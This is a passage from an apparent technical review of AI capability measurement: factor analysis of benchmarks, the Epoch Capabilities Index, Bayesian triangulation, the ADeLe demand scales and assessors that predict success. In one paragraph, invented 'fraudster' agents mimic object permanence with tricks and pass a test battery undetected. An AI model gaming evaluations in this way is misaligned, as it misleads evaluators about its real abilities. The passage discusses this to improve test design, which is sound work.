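| U | 40 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| V | 40 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
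| W | 40 | 35 | 0 | 5 |

If the table contains only systems P, Q, R and S, the reading scores are all the same, so they cannot correlate with anything. The analysis then finds a maths factor but no reading factor, even though all four systems can read.

If we add T and U, which read badly but are average at maths, the scores on the two reading tests rise and fall together, and their correlation with the maths scores is exactly zero. The analysis then finds two factors, reading and maths, and each explains half the variance.

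If the analyst instead adds V and W, which are bad at both reading and maths, the two scores correlate at 0.75. The first component explains 88% of the variance and looks like general ability. P, Q, R and S have the same scores in all three analyses. Results that change in this way depending on which other systems are in the table are population-dependent.

This is the ADeLe Team's main objection to using factor analysis on AI. The structure of human abilities is stable enough for psychologists to compare one sample of people with another, but developers replace AI systems every few months. An ability that all models of a generation have, or all lack, will not appear as a factor. The team also point out that a factor can appear only if the benchmarks test for it, and that psychologists needed decades to build a varied enough set of tests for people.

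Real tables often contain systems like V and W, because old models are worse than new ones at almost everything. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between the rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

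Zhu tried to measure this effect using a public leaderboard's July 2026 results for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three explained together. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, that share fell to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that it may not have fallen. Even if the fall is real, the adjustment also removed some real progress, because newer models are better.

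### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it to deal with a practical problem. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, or even months, so old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

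score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the item response formula without the guessing rate, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope, α, replaces the discrimination parameter.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model has taken both. Suppose also that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 2 units harder than the easy one. The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, which places it 2 units below the third model. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which places it 1 unit above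 the third model. The new model is therefore 3 units above the old one, even though they have no test in common.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a full table. The fit determines only the relative sizes of the differences between models, so the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For its public index, Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index lists only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

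Epoch AI's figures from late summer 2026 include these:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 151 to 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 below them, both at 166. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

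The index is mainly used to track the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When the index was launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate how fast training methods improve. They found that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year, although estimates for different families of models ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. In their simulations, the scale usually detected a sudden acceleration in progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration.

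### Whether the scale shifts

The ADeLe Team argue that the index has the same weakness as factor analysis, because its scale depends on models and benchmarks that change every few months. Epoch AI accepts that a model's value may shift slightly even when nobody has tested the model again, because each update fits all the data together.

Published figures show how large the changes have been. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani gave Epoch AI's values as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By late summer they were 162.5 and 161.7. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave 164 for Fable 5.1, and the October newsletter gave 166. New results for these models may explain part of the changes.

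A shift of two points equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate and is smaller than the margin of error for any of these models. Fable 5 also stayed just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. So far, the instability matters little for comparing models released a year apart. It matters more for reports that a new model leads by one point, though the margin of error is already a reason not to rely on such a small lead.

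The scale can shift much further when the benchmarks change as well. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which it described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report of the model's test results. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the card, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few results connect the two sets of data, so an evaluator can use either Anthropic's version or the public index to follow a trend, but should not compare scores between them. The ADeLe Team add that the card discusses the instability of such scales.

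Even with the same questions and answers, the index depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. They would prefer to use results on individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only averages.

The gap between two models' scores also depends on the formula. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions set these intervals, much as they do for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them.

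### What a single number can predict

Supporters of a common scale can accept most of this. They need a way to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 using the few results that exist, and the ability-oriented alternatives usually require far more data on each model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can describe a model's capabilities, but chose one for simplicity.

A single number also predicts average scores fairly well. For each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden ones. Three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement, although parallel analysis had supported keeping only one factor. The advantage of using three factors disappeared with prediction methods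 based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

Parallel analysis and the prediction test gave different results because parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains a good deal of variance, whereas a much weaker pattern can still improve a forecast. Prediction is the more relevant test for ability-oriented evaluation. But each hidden benchmark closely resembled some of the other eleven, so Zhu's figures do not show how well either method would predict performance on a new kind of task.

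The remaining errors can matter a great deal to a particular user. Ho and colleagues found that their scale underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software benchmark. On a benchmark about recognising places in pictures, it underestimated Google's Gemini models and overestimated several Claude models. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167, so a software firm that went by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for its purposes.

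A high value on the index also does not guarantee good results at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest values on the index.

### Separating ability from size

Model size also complicates factor analysis of language models, a problem psychologists don't face with people. Developers choose how large to make a model, and larger models do better on most tests. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with model size, they will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other even if nothing else connects them. An analyst who doesn't account for model size may find a general factor that mostly reflects size.

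Kearns found this in results on the separate tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. The results came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose sizes are mostly known. Zhu reports that an ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the explained variance and closely followed the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Zhu also reports that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. Size therefore accounts for a good part of the general factor, but scores on different tasks are still clearly correlated after its effect is removed.

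Computer scientists had already developed a way to include size, called observational scaling laws. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, who reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components. The components explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explained about 80%. Ruan and colleagues assumed that a model's levels on these components rise with the computation used to train it, at a rate that depends on the model's family. They could then predict from weaker models how stronger ones would do on complex tasks. These predictions were more accurate than ones based directly on computation or size.

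Kearns objects that principal components have no error term, so the quirks of particular benchmarks get counted as abilities. The components therefore fit the benchmarks in the table closely but generalize less well to others. The structured capabilities model combines scaling laws with factor analysis. A system's size helps determine its levels on several abilities, and those levels determine its scores, apart from some error. Two systems of equal size can therefore have different abilities, and a bad question in one benchmark need not change the estimate of either system's abilities.

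Kearns found that this model fitted the leaderboard data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and did not produce the dominant factor that had stood in for size. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

The model requires the size of each system, which developers of the leading systems mostly keep secret. Zhu therefore used release date instead, but date is a rougher substitute because a company may release a large model and a small one on the same day. The structured model still estimates its loadings from a population of systems, so it would not detect an ability that all of them share equally. To detect such an ability, an evaluator has to compare a system's successes and failures with what each item requires, which is possible with the results of one system.

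## Estimating abilities from the results of one system

A single failure rarely shows which ability a system lacks. Suppose an agent in a simulated arena sees a reward disappear behind one of three walls and can reach it only by going over a ramp. To get the reward, the agent has to treat it as still existing when it is out of sight (what psychologists call object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and find its way over the ramp. If the agent fails, it could lack any of these three abilities, and a hundred more failures on the same kind of item would not show which.

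Results on other kinds of item can narrow this down. If the agent crosses ramps easily when it can see the reward, and does well on memory tests that involve no hidden objects, it probably lacks object permanence. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) calls this reasoning triangulation. Its method applies triangulation to many items and several abilities at once, and needs results from only one system.

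### From failures back to abilities

The inference uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating the probability of an explanation given new results. In this example, the evaluator initially assumes the agent has a 50% chance of having each of the three abilities. The evaluator also assumes that an agent solves an item 95% of the time if it has every ability the item requires, and 5% of the time otherwise.

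| Results so far | Probability that the agent lacks object permanence |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| It fails the item with the hidden reward | 57% |
| It also solves an item that requires only memory and navigation | 85% |
| It also solves a second item of that kind | 94% |

The failure alone is weak evidence about object permanence, because poor memory or poor navigation would explain it just as well. The two successes make those explanations unlikely. The evaluator can then predict that the agent will fail other items in which the reward is out of sight.

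Real agents have different levels of an ability, and items require different levels of it. To account for this, an expert draws a diagram that Burden and colleagues call a measurement layout. It connects the features of an item, such as the distance to the reward, with the agent's abilities, and includes a formula for each connection. In a typical formula, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as the agent's ability increases relative to the item's demand.

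If an item requires two abilities, the expert multiplies the chances of success on each. An agent with a 90% chance of seeing the reward and a 20% chance of reaching it gets it 18% of the time. If one ability can make up for another, the expert adds them. The layout can also include biases, such as a tendency to turn left, and a noise level for failures that nothing else explains. Software searches for the combinations of abilities, biases and noise that make the agent's results most probable, and gives a range for each.

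### Real competitors and invented agents

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents searched for rewards in a 3D arena. They used 69 fairly simple items and the results of 68 entrants, whose design they knew nothing about. Their layout had two abilities, navigation and vision. Items required more navigation when the reward was far away or behind the agent, and more vision when the reward was small.

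One entrant, Juohmaru, solved 54% of the items. The method estimated its navigation at 2.5 (standard deviation 1.08) on a scale from 0 to 5.3, and its vision at 0.92 (standard deviation 0.44) on a scale from 0 to 1.9. Such wide margins are unsurprising with only 69 right-or-wrong results. Another entrant, Trrrr, solved 99% of the items, and the method placed it at the top of both scales. It could evidently handle the hardest items in the set, but there is no way to tell how much harder the items could have been before it failed.

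The researchers also held back a fifth of the items and forecast the results on them. For entrants that had solved between 20% and 70% of the items, these forecasts were more accurate than those based on the average success rate.

Nobody knows the true abilities of real entrants, so the researchers split into two teams for a stricter test. Team A invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results on part of O-PIAAGETS, a battery of over 13,000 object-permanence items. Team B drew a layout with seven abilities and tried to work out each agent's profile from the results alone. The layout defined the demand for object permanence as the number of hiding places multiplied by the time the reward spent out of sight, so three hiding places for four seconds would be exactly as hard as two hiding places for six seconds. An expert has to make assumptions like this in every layout.

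Team B described the agent correctly in about 75% of cases. It did particularly well with agents that had object permanence but a serious weakness elsewhere, a combination that an average score would not have revealed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. Guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of about 0.29 if the true abilities were spread evenly over the scale, and 0.5 if they were all at one end or the other.

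One of Team B's mistakes involved an agent that Team A had given object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout had no feature for the type of task, so Team B concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. This conclusion was reasonable, because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. The layout should have had a feature for cups, and the battery should have included cup tasks with platforms.

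Team B also failed to spot the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where they had last seen the reward. If such a trick works on every item in the battery, the agent gets the same results as one with the real ability. The same problem arose with the program that chose the panel with less ink when the dots were of equal size. Triangulation can rule out a cause only if the layout includes it and the items separate its effects from those of other causes.

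Burden and colleagues say the biggest challenge for their method is that it needs detailed expert knowledge and carefully built test batteries. An expert on object permanence would have to start again for legal reasoning, and someone has to record the relevant features of every item. A layout with many abilities also needs many items, so the researchers recommend estimating a few abilities at a time.

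### Eighteen scales for any question in text

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents a method in which experts do most of their work only once. The researchers wrote 18 general rubrics and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o use them to rate what each item requires. They call the collection of rated items ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They released the work as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

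| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
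| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

The cognitive abilities come from seven of the 14 that Hernández-Orallo and Vold listed. The researchers split some of the seven into narrower abilities and left out others on the list, such as auditory processing, that do not apply to text. In 2026, researchers extended the approach from abilities to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

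Atypicality is how unlikely an item is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. Volume is the amount of work an item takes. Ten simple additions need no more quantitative reasoning than one, but a model that gets each addition right 97% of the time will get all ten right only 74% of the time. A separate rating, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for lucky guesses. A question with four options normally gets 75.

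The 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 (level 5 or higher). Each rubric describes the levels and gives three example items for each. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look requires keeping track of her false belief, which may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

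For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The researchers noticed that about one person in 100 could answer a level-3 question and one in 10,000 a level-5 question, and they adopted this tenfold step per level as a rule of thumb for all the scales. They define the levels formally using random groups of 10, 100, 1,000 people and so on. An item is at level 3 if 1,000 is the smallest size at which at least 95% of groups would include someone who gets it right. The paper refers to the highest such level, but this must be a slip, because a larger group is always more likely to include someone who answers correctly.

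The researchers collected 21,996 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly ones presented at AI conferences in 2024. They removed items that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked. They then removed about 12% of the remaining items because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. This left 16,108 items, and the researchers accept that this selection may have introduced some bias.

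The researchers then tested 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models and four fairly small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, a reduced set of 6,179 items produces similar ability profiles at lower cost.

### Choosing items and fitting a curve

Items that require only one ability would give the cleanest estimate of it, but they are rare. Testing every combination of demands is also impossible, since 18 scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion. The researchers therefore use items on which no other demand is higher than the one they are studying. For example, to find a model's success rate at level 2 of an ability, they use items that require level 2 of that ability and at most level 2 of every other.

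The supplement gives examples of items that require level 2 of identifying relevant information. One, a question about a population, has no demand above level 2, so the researchers count it towards the success rate at that level. Another, about a 58-year-old man, also requires level 5 knowledge of applied sciences. A model that fails this item probably lacks that knowledge, so the researchers count the item at level 5 of applied sciences instead.

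For each ability, this gives up to five success rates, one for each level from 1 to 5. The researchers fit a falling curve to them, using the item response formula without the guessing rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))).

The demand, d, replaces the difficulty, and k is the steepness of the curve. The ability, a, is the demand at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If a is 4.3 and k is 1, the model has about a 91% chance at level 2, a 57% chance at level 4 and a 33% chance at level 5.

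Psychologists have used the 50% point as a convention since at least the 1930s. The curve is steepest there, so a small difference between ability and demand has the greatest effect on the result. Under this convention, a model with an ability of 4 solves only half of the items at level 4. Someone who needs a 90% success rate has to look at lower levels. A model with an ability of 4.3 reaches that rate at about level 2.1 if k is 1, and at about level 3.2 if k is 2. Two models with the same ability can therefore be reliable up to different levels.

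Strictly speaking, the published ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. This is almost the same as the 50% point for a model that solves nearly all the easiest items, but the two differ for weak models. For example, if k is 1 and the curve crosses 50% at −1, the area is about 0.3, so the model has a positive ability even though it would fail most items with no demands.

This calculation uses only the results of the model being evaluated, so adding new models to the study would not change the existing ability estimates, whereas it could change estimates from factor analysis.

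### What happens when hard items multiply

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest of the Llama models tested, illustrates the difference between performance and ability. For knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 of the 16,108 items qualified. The model solved 62% of them, and its ability, estimated from the curve, was 4.3.

Suppose someone repeats each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times. These items would make up about 99% of the new set, and the model's average would fall below 40%. But its success rate at level 5 would not change, so the curve would stay the same and the ability would still be 4.3.

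This works because the method calculates a success rate for each level and gives the levels equal weight, as long as each has at least 100 items. The estimate therefore no longer depends on how many hard items there are, but it still depends on what kind they are. Suppose half of the level-5 items are about chemistry and half about astronomy, and a model solves 10% of the first and 60% of the second. Its success rate at level 5 is 35%. If someone adds astronomy items until there are three for every chemistry item, the success rate rises to 47.5% and the estimated ability rises too, although the model has not changed.

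### Model size and reasoning

Among the 15 models, scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size. Larger models scored higher, and small models trained to imitate a larger one scored lower. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. More surprisingly, they also did better at understanding other minds. These advantages appeared even in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

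The study did not include the Qwen models that DeepSeek had started from, so some of the advantage could come from those models rather than from the reasoning training. OpenAI's o1 showed similar strengths, which makes the Qwen models less likely to be the whole explanation.

Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, going from the second-largest model to the largest (from 90 billion to 405 billion parameters for Llama) raised nearly every ability only slightly. An average benchmark score can also level off because the remaining items are wrongly marked or because the score is close to 100%. The researchers argue that their scales avoid these problems and so show a real slowdown in the benefits of size.

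The profiles also help to explain why a model can seem good at mathematical reasoning on one benchmark and poor at it on another. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model solved 90.5% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, but only 13.3% of the hard section of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while the hard olympiad problems require about level 4 and sometimes level 5.

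The researchers also describe such comparisons as causal explanations. They argue that the model's GSM8K score would hardly change if its quantitative reasoning fell to 3, but would drop sharply if it fell to 1. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by lowering the model's ability. Some of the failures could also be due to another feature of the olympiad problems that tends to accompany a high level of reasoning.

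### How far the ratings can be trusted

An ability estimate can only be accurate if the ratings it is based on are accurate. To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers took 50 items for each of the 18 scales and had three people from a group of five rate each item. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 if the raters agree completely and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random choices would. Agreement among the people ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales and averaged 0.83.

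The raters then settled on a consensus rating for each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings were two or more levels apart and took a majority vote on the rest. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86. The 2025 preprint at one point calls this range a correlation, but the *Nature* version consistently gives it as r_WG.

The researchers count anything above 0.7 as good agreement, which is lenient for this purpose. By the usual formula for a scale with six levels, two raters who differed by exactly one level on every item would still score 0.83. GPT-4o's average therefore means its ratings were typically within about one level of the consensus. Since one level is supposed to mean a tenfold change in the share of people who can answer, the rating of any single item is fairly rough.

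All five raters co-wrote the paper, yet its discussion section describes the ratings as independently validated by humans. They would have understood the rubrics better than most readers, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rubrics are clear to outsiders. Even so, they reported misreading some terms, lacking the knowledge to judge some items and getting tired. Using outside raters would be a better test and easy to do.

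There is some evidence that the results do not depend on GPT-4o in particular. Average agreement with the consensus was 0.83 when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o, but only 0.74 with a much smaller Llama model.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, which could be a problem if it misjudged the items that it could not answer. The researchers checked whether its disagreements with the consensus were correlated with its failures. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, and they concluded that there was little or no connection. But the correlations for individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With 50 items per scale, chance alone would put about one of the 18 above 0.28 or below −0.28, and five were outside that range. The errors may well be harmless overall, since some correlations are positive and others negative, but they do not look purely random.

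### What a difference in levels means

The researchers want to compare abilities across scales, so that a model with 4 in logic and 3 in knowledge is stronger in logic. This relies on the tenfold rule, which they had not tested on people and left for future work to calibrate. Romero and colleagues estimated a step well above ten for volume and well below ten for knowledge, which suggests that the rule does not hold. Until someone corrects the scales, comparing two models on one scale is safer than comparing one model's results on two scales.

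The *Nature* version makes the even stronger claim that ratios are meaningful, so that an item at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. It says that doubling a demand halves the log odds of success, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The fitted curve doesn't fit this description. With an ability of 4.3 and a k of 1, doubling the demand from level 2 to level 4 reduces the log odds from 2.3 to 0.3, about an eighth of their earlier value. An ability of 4 is higher than an ability of 2, but there is no good reason to call it twice as high.

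### Abilities that the battery cannot separate

When an item has several equally high demands, the method counts it towards all of them. The supplement includes a question about a Baron Todd that requires level 3 of attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality. If a model fails this question, the model's success rate at level 3 falls on all three scales. A measurement layout would use other items to work out which of the three demands caused the failure, but the ADeLe curves treat each scale separately.

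This can make a model look weak at something it does well. Suppose a model solves 95% of level-4 science items that require little logic but only 20% of those that also require level-4 logic. If 60 out of 100 level-4 science items require that much logic, the model solves 50 of the 100, and its estimated ability in science is about 4. If only 20 of the 100 do, it solves 80, and the estimate is much higher.

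Demands often rise together in the ADeLe items. The scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with a metacognition scale and with logical reasoning. Atypicality and volume also correlate highly with many other demands. The researchers attribute these correlations to the benchmarks they chose. Like Hernández-Orallo and Vold, they count two abilities as different if a system could conceivably have one without the other. This criterion is a good reason to keep separate scales, but it does not help to separate a model's scores on them if the battery contains few tasks that require one ability without the other.

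The *Nature* version is right that the values of abilities are completely independent of other AI systems, but it goes too far in saying the same of other tasks. The supplement acknowledges that the way of choosing items makes the results depend on the correlations in the battery. The researchers recommend adding "purer" items with only a few demands, which would reduce this dependence.

Some scales also have very little data. The preprint warns that only about 300 items test the understanding of other minds and that readers should interpret those results with caution. The main text of the *Nature* version repeats the finding that reasoning models are better at it but omits the warning, though the supplement acknowledges that the benchmarks contain few items that require much of this ability. The shortage of items and the odd result from Romero and colleagues, in which higher-rated items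 on this scale seemed easier for people, make the advantage of reasoning models much less certain here than in logic, which has far more items.

### Models beyond the top level

The best models in the study still solved a good share of the items at level 5, so some of their abilities were extrapolated to values above 5. The strongest of the 15 models, o1, dates from December 2024, and today's leading models would probably exceed the top of the scales on more abilities. The researchers list the shortage of good items at level 5 and above among the study's main limitations and say the scales will have to be extended.

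To make every curve come down, they add an imaginary result at level 20, where they assume a model never succeeds. This assumed zero carries half of the total weight in the fit. In the supplement, they call the assumption plausible given what the levels mean. By the tenfold rule, only one person in 10 billion billion could solve an item at level 20, which puts it beyond any human being. However, a machine's success need not fall at the same rate as people's.

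The assumed zero hardly matters for a model whose success rate drops below 50% within the five levels. Llama's curve for natural sciences, for example, would be close to zero by level 20 even without the assumption. The assumed zero matters much more when success falls slowly. Suppose a model solves 85%, 84%, 83%, 82% and 80% of the items at levels 1 to 5. A curve through these results alone crosses 50% at about level 22. With an assumed zero at level 20, it crosses at about level 8, and with a zero at level 15, at about level 7. These differences in ability come entirely from the assumption.

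The researchers expect that adding items at levels 7 or 8 would not change the estimates for older systems, because those systems would probably fail the new items. That is reasonable for a model with an ability of 3. But for a model with an extrapolated ability of 8, results at level 7 would replace a guess with a measurement, and the estimate could change a lot.

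## Whether inferred abilities predict success on unseen tasks

An evaluator can check an ability estimate by using it to forecast results that were not used to produce it. The check gets harder as the new items become less familiar. For example, MMLU-Pro, one of the 20 benchmarks in the ADeLe battery, consists of multiple-choice questions in 14 tasks, one per subject. An evaluator could fit a predictor to some of its law questions and forecast a model's results on the others. A harder check leaves out every law question, which makes law a new task, although the predictor can still be fitted to data from the other 13 subjects. The hardest check leaves out all of MMLU-Pro and treats it as a new benchmark.

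A benchmark that is new in this sense may still be fairly similar to those used to train the predictor. The 20 benchmarks come from only nine papers, and one paper supplied six of them, all about dates and time. If an evaluator leaves out one of the six, the predictor can still learn from the other five.

### Ranking items and estimating chances

The predictor in these tests is usually an assessor, a separate model trained on a system's past results to estimate the system's chance of success on each new item. José Hernández-Orallo, Wout Schellaert and Fernando Martínez-Plumed introduced the idea in 2022. A good assessor must rank the items correctly and give probabilities that match how often the system succeeds.

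Evaluators measure the ranking with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen item the system solved had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen item it failed. Suppose an assessor gives five items chances of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the system solves the first, second and fourth. The assessor correctly ranks five of the six possible pairs of a solved and a failed item. The exception is the pair where it gave the solved fourth item 40% and the failed third item 60%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

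If the assessor halved all five chances, the AUROC would stay the same, but the forecasts would be much too low. Calibration error measures this mistake. The evaluator groups items with similar forecasts and compares the average forecast in each group with the share that the system solved. Suppose the system solves 80 of the 100 items forecast at 90%, and 96 of the 300 items forecast at 30%. The gaps are 10 and 2 percentage points. Weighted by the number of items, they average 4 points, a calibration error of 0.04.

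A predictor needs to do well on both calibration and AUROC. If a system solves 60% of a benchmark, a forecast of 60% for every item has no calibration error, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish the items the system solves from those it fails.

### Three predictors for 15 models

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports the main experiment, which compares three assessors for each of 15 language models. The first is a random forest that receives an item's demand levels on the 18 ADeLe scales and its unguessability. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which sorts items by a series of conditions, such as whether they require more than level 3 of logical reasoning.

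The second assessor is also a random forest, but it uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the words in the question. The third is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model under test, while the demand-based forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once the items were rated.

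The table gives the average AUROC from the 2025 preprint, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to models that solved more items.

| Test | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from known tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

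The figures for demand levels that the supplement to the *Nature* version quotes differ from these by at most 0.002.

The demand levels rank items no better than the fine-tuned Llama on known tasks, but they are better calibrated. Their performance drops less than that of the fine-tuned Llama or the word embeddings on new tasks and new benchmarks. The word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, so what the forest learned from the wording of the old questions did not help it predict success on the new ones.

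The result for known tasks is the least impressive of the three, because a predictor can do well there by knowing only which task an item comes from. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 date problems and 30 of 100 olympiad problems. A predictor that gives every date problem 95% and every olympiad problem 30% has an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half, although it cannot predict which olympiad problems the model will solve. The preprint's baseline is the model's overall average, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model's average on each task would be a much harder baseline to beat. That average would not be available for a new task, so the other two results, 0.81 and 0.75, are better evidence that the demand levels are useful.

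### Reasoning models on new benchmarks

The drop in AUROC between known tasks and new benchmarks differed widely by type of model, which the average does not show. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.87 to 0.82 for the largest Llama model, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The larger DeepSeek reasoning models had drops similar to o1's. For o1 on new benchmarks, predictions based on demand levels had only a slightly higher AUROC than the fine-tuned Llama's predictions (0.710 against 0.704), but their calibration error was much smaller (0.015 against 0.095).

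A drop in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.71 would matter to a company that uses the forecasts to decide which of o1's answers a person should check. The model failed about 16% of the items. If the assessor's scores for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width, checking the fifth of items with the lowest forecasts would catch about 62% of the failures at an AUROC of 0.85 and about 42% at 0.71. Checking a random fifth would catch 20%.

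The preprint gives two reasons for the decline. The 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, so a new benchmark may contain combinations absent from the forest's training data. The tasks also include too few very hard items to show where the strongest models begin to fail. The researchers expect that with a battery covering the combinations well, forecasts for new tasks and benchmarks would be as good as those for known tasks. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis.

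Demand levels may not predict some failures, however large the battery is. Two phrasings of the same question would normally get the same ratings, yet a model may answer one correctly and the other wrongly. Reasoning models also give different answers on different runs. Mistakes in the ratings or in the automatic grading of answers lower the AUROC further, so the forecasts may be somewhat more accurate than measured.

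### The advantage of a strong annotator

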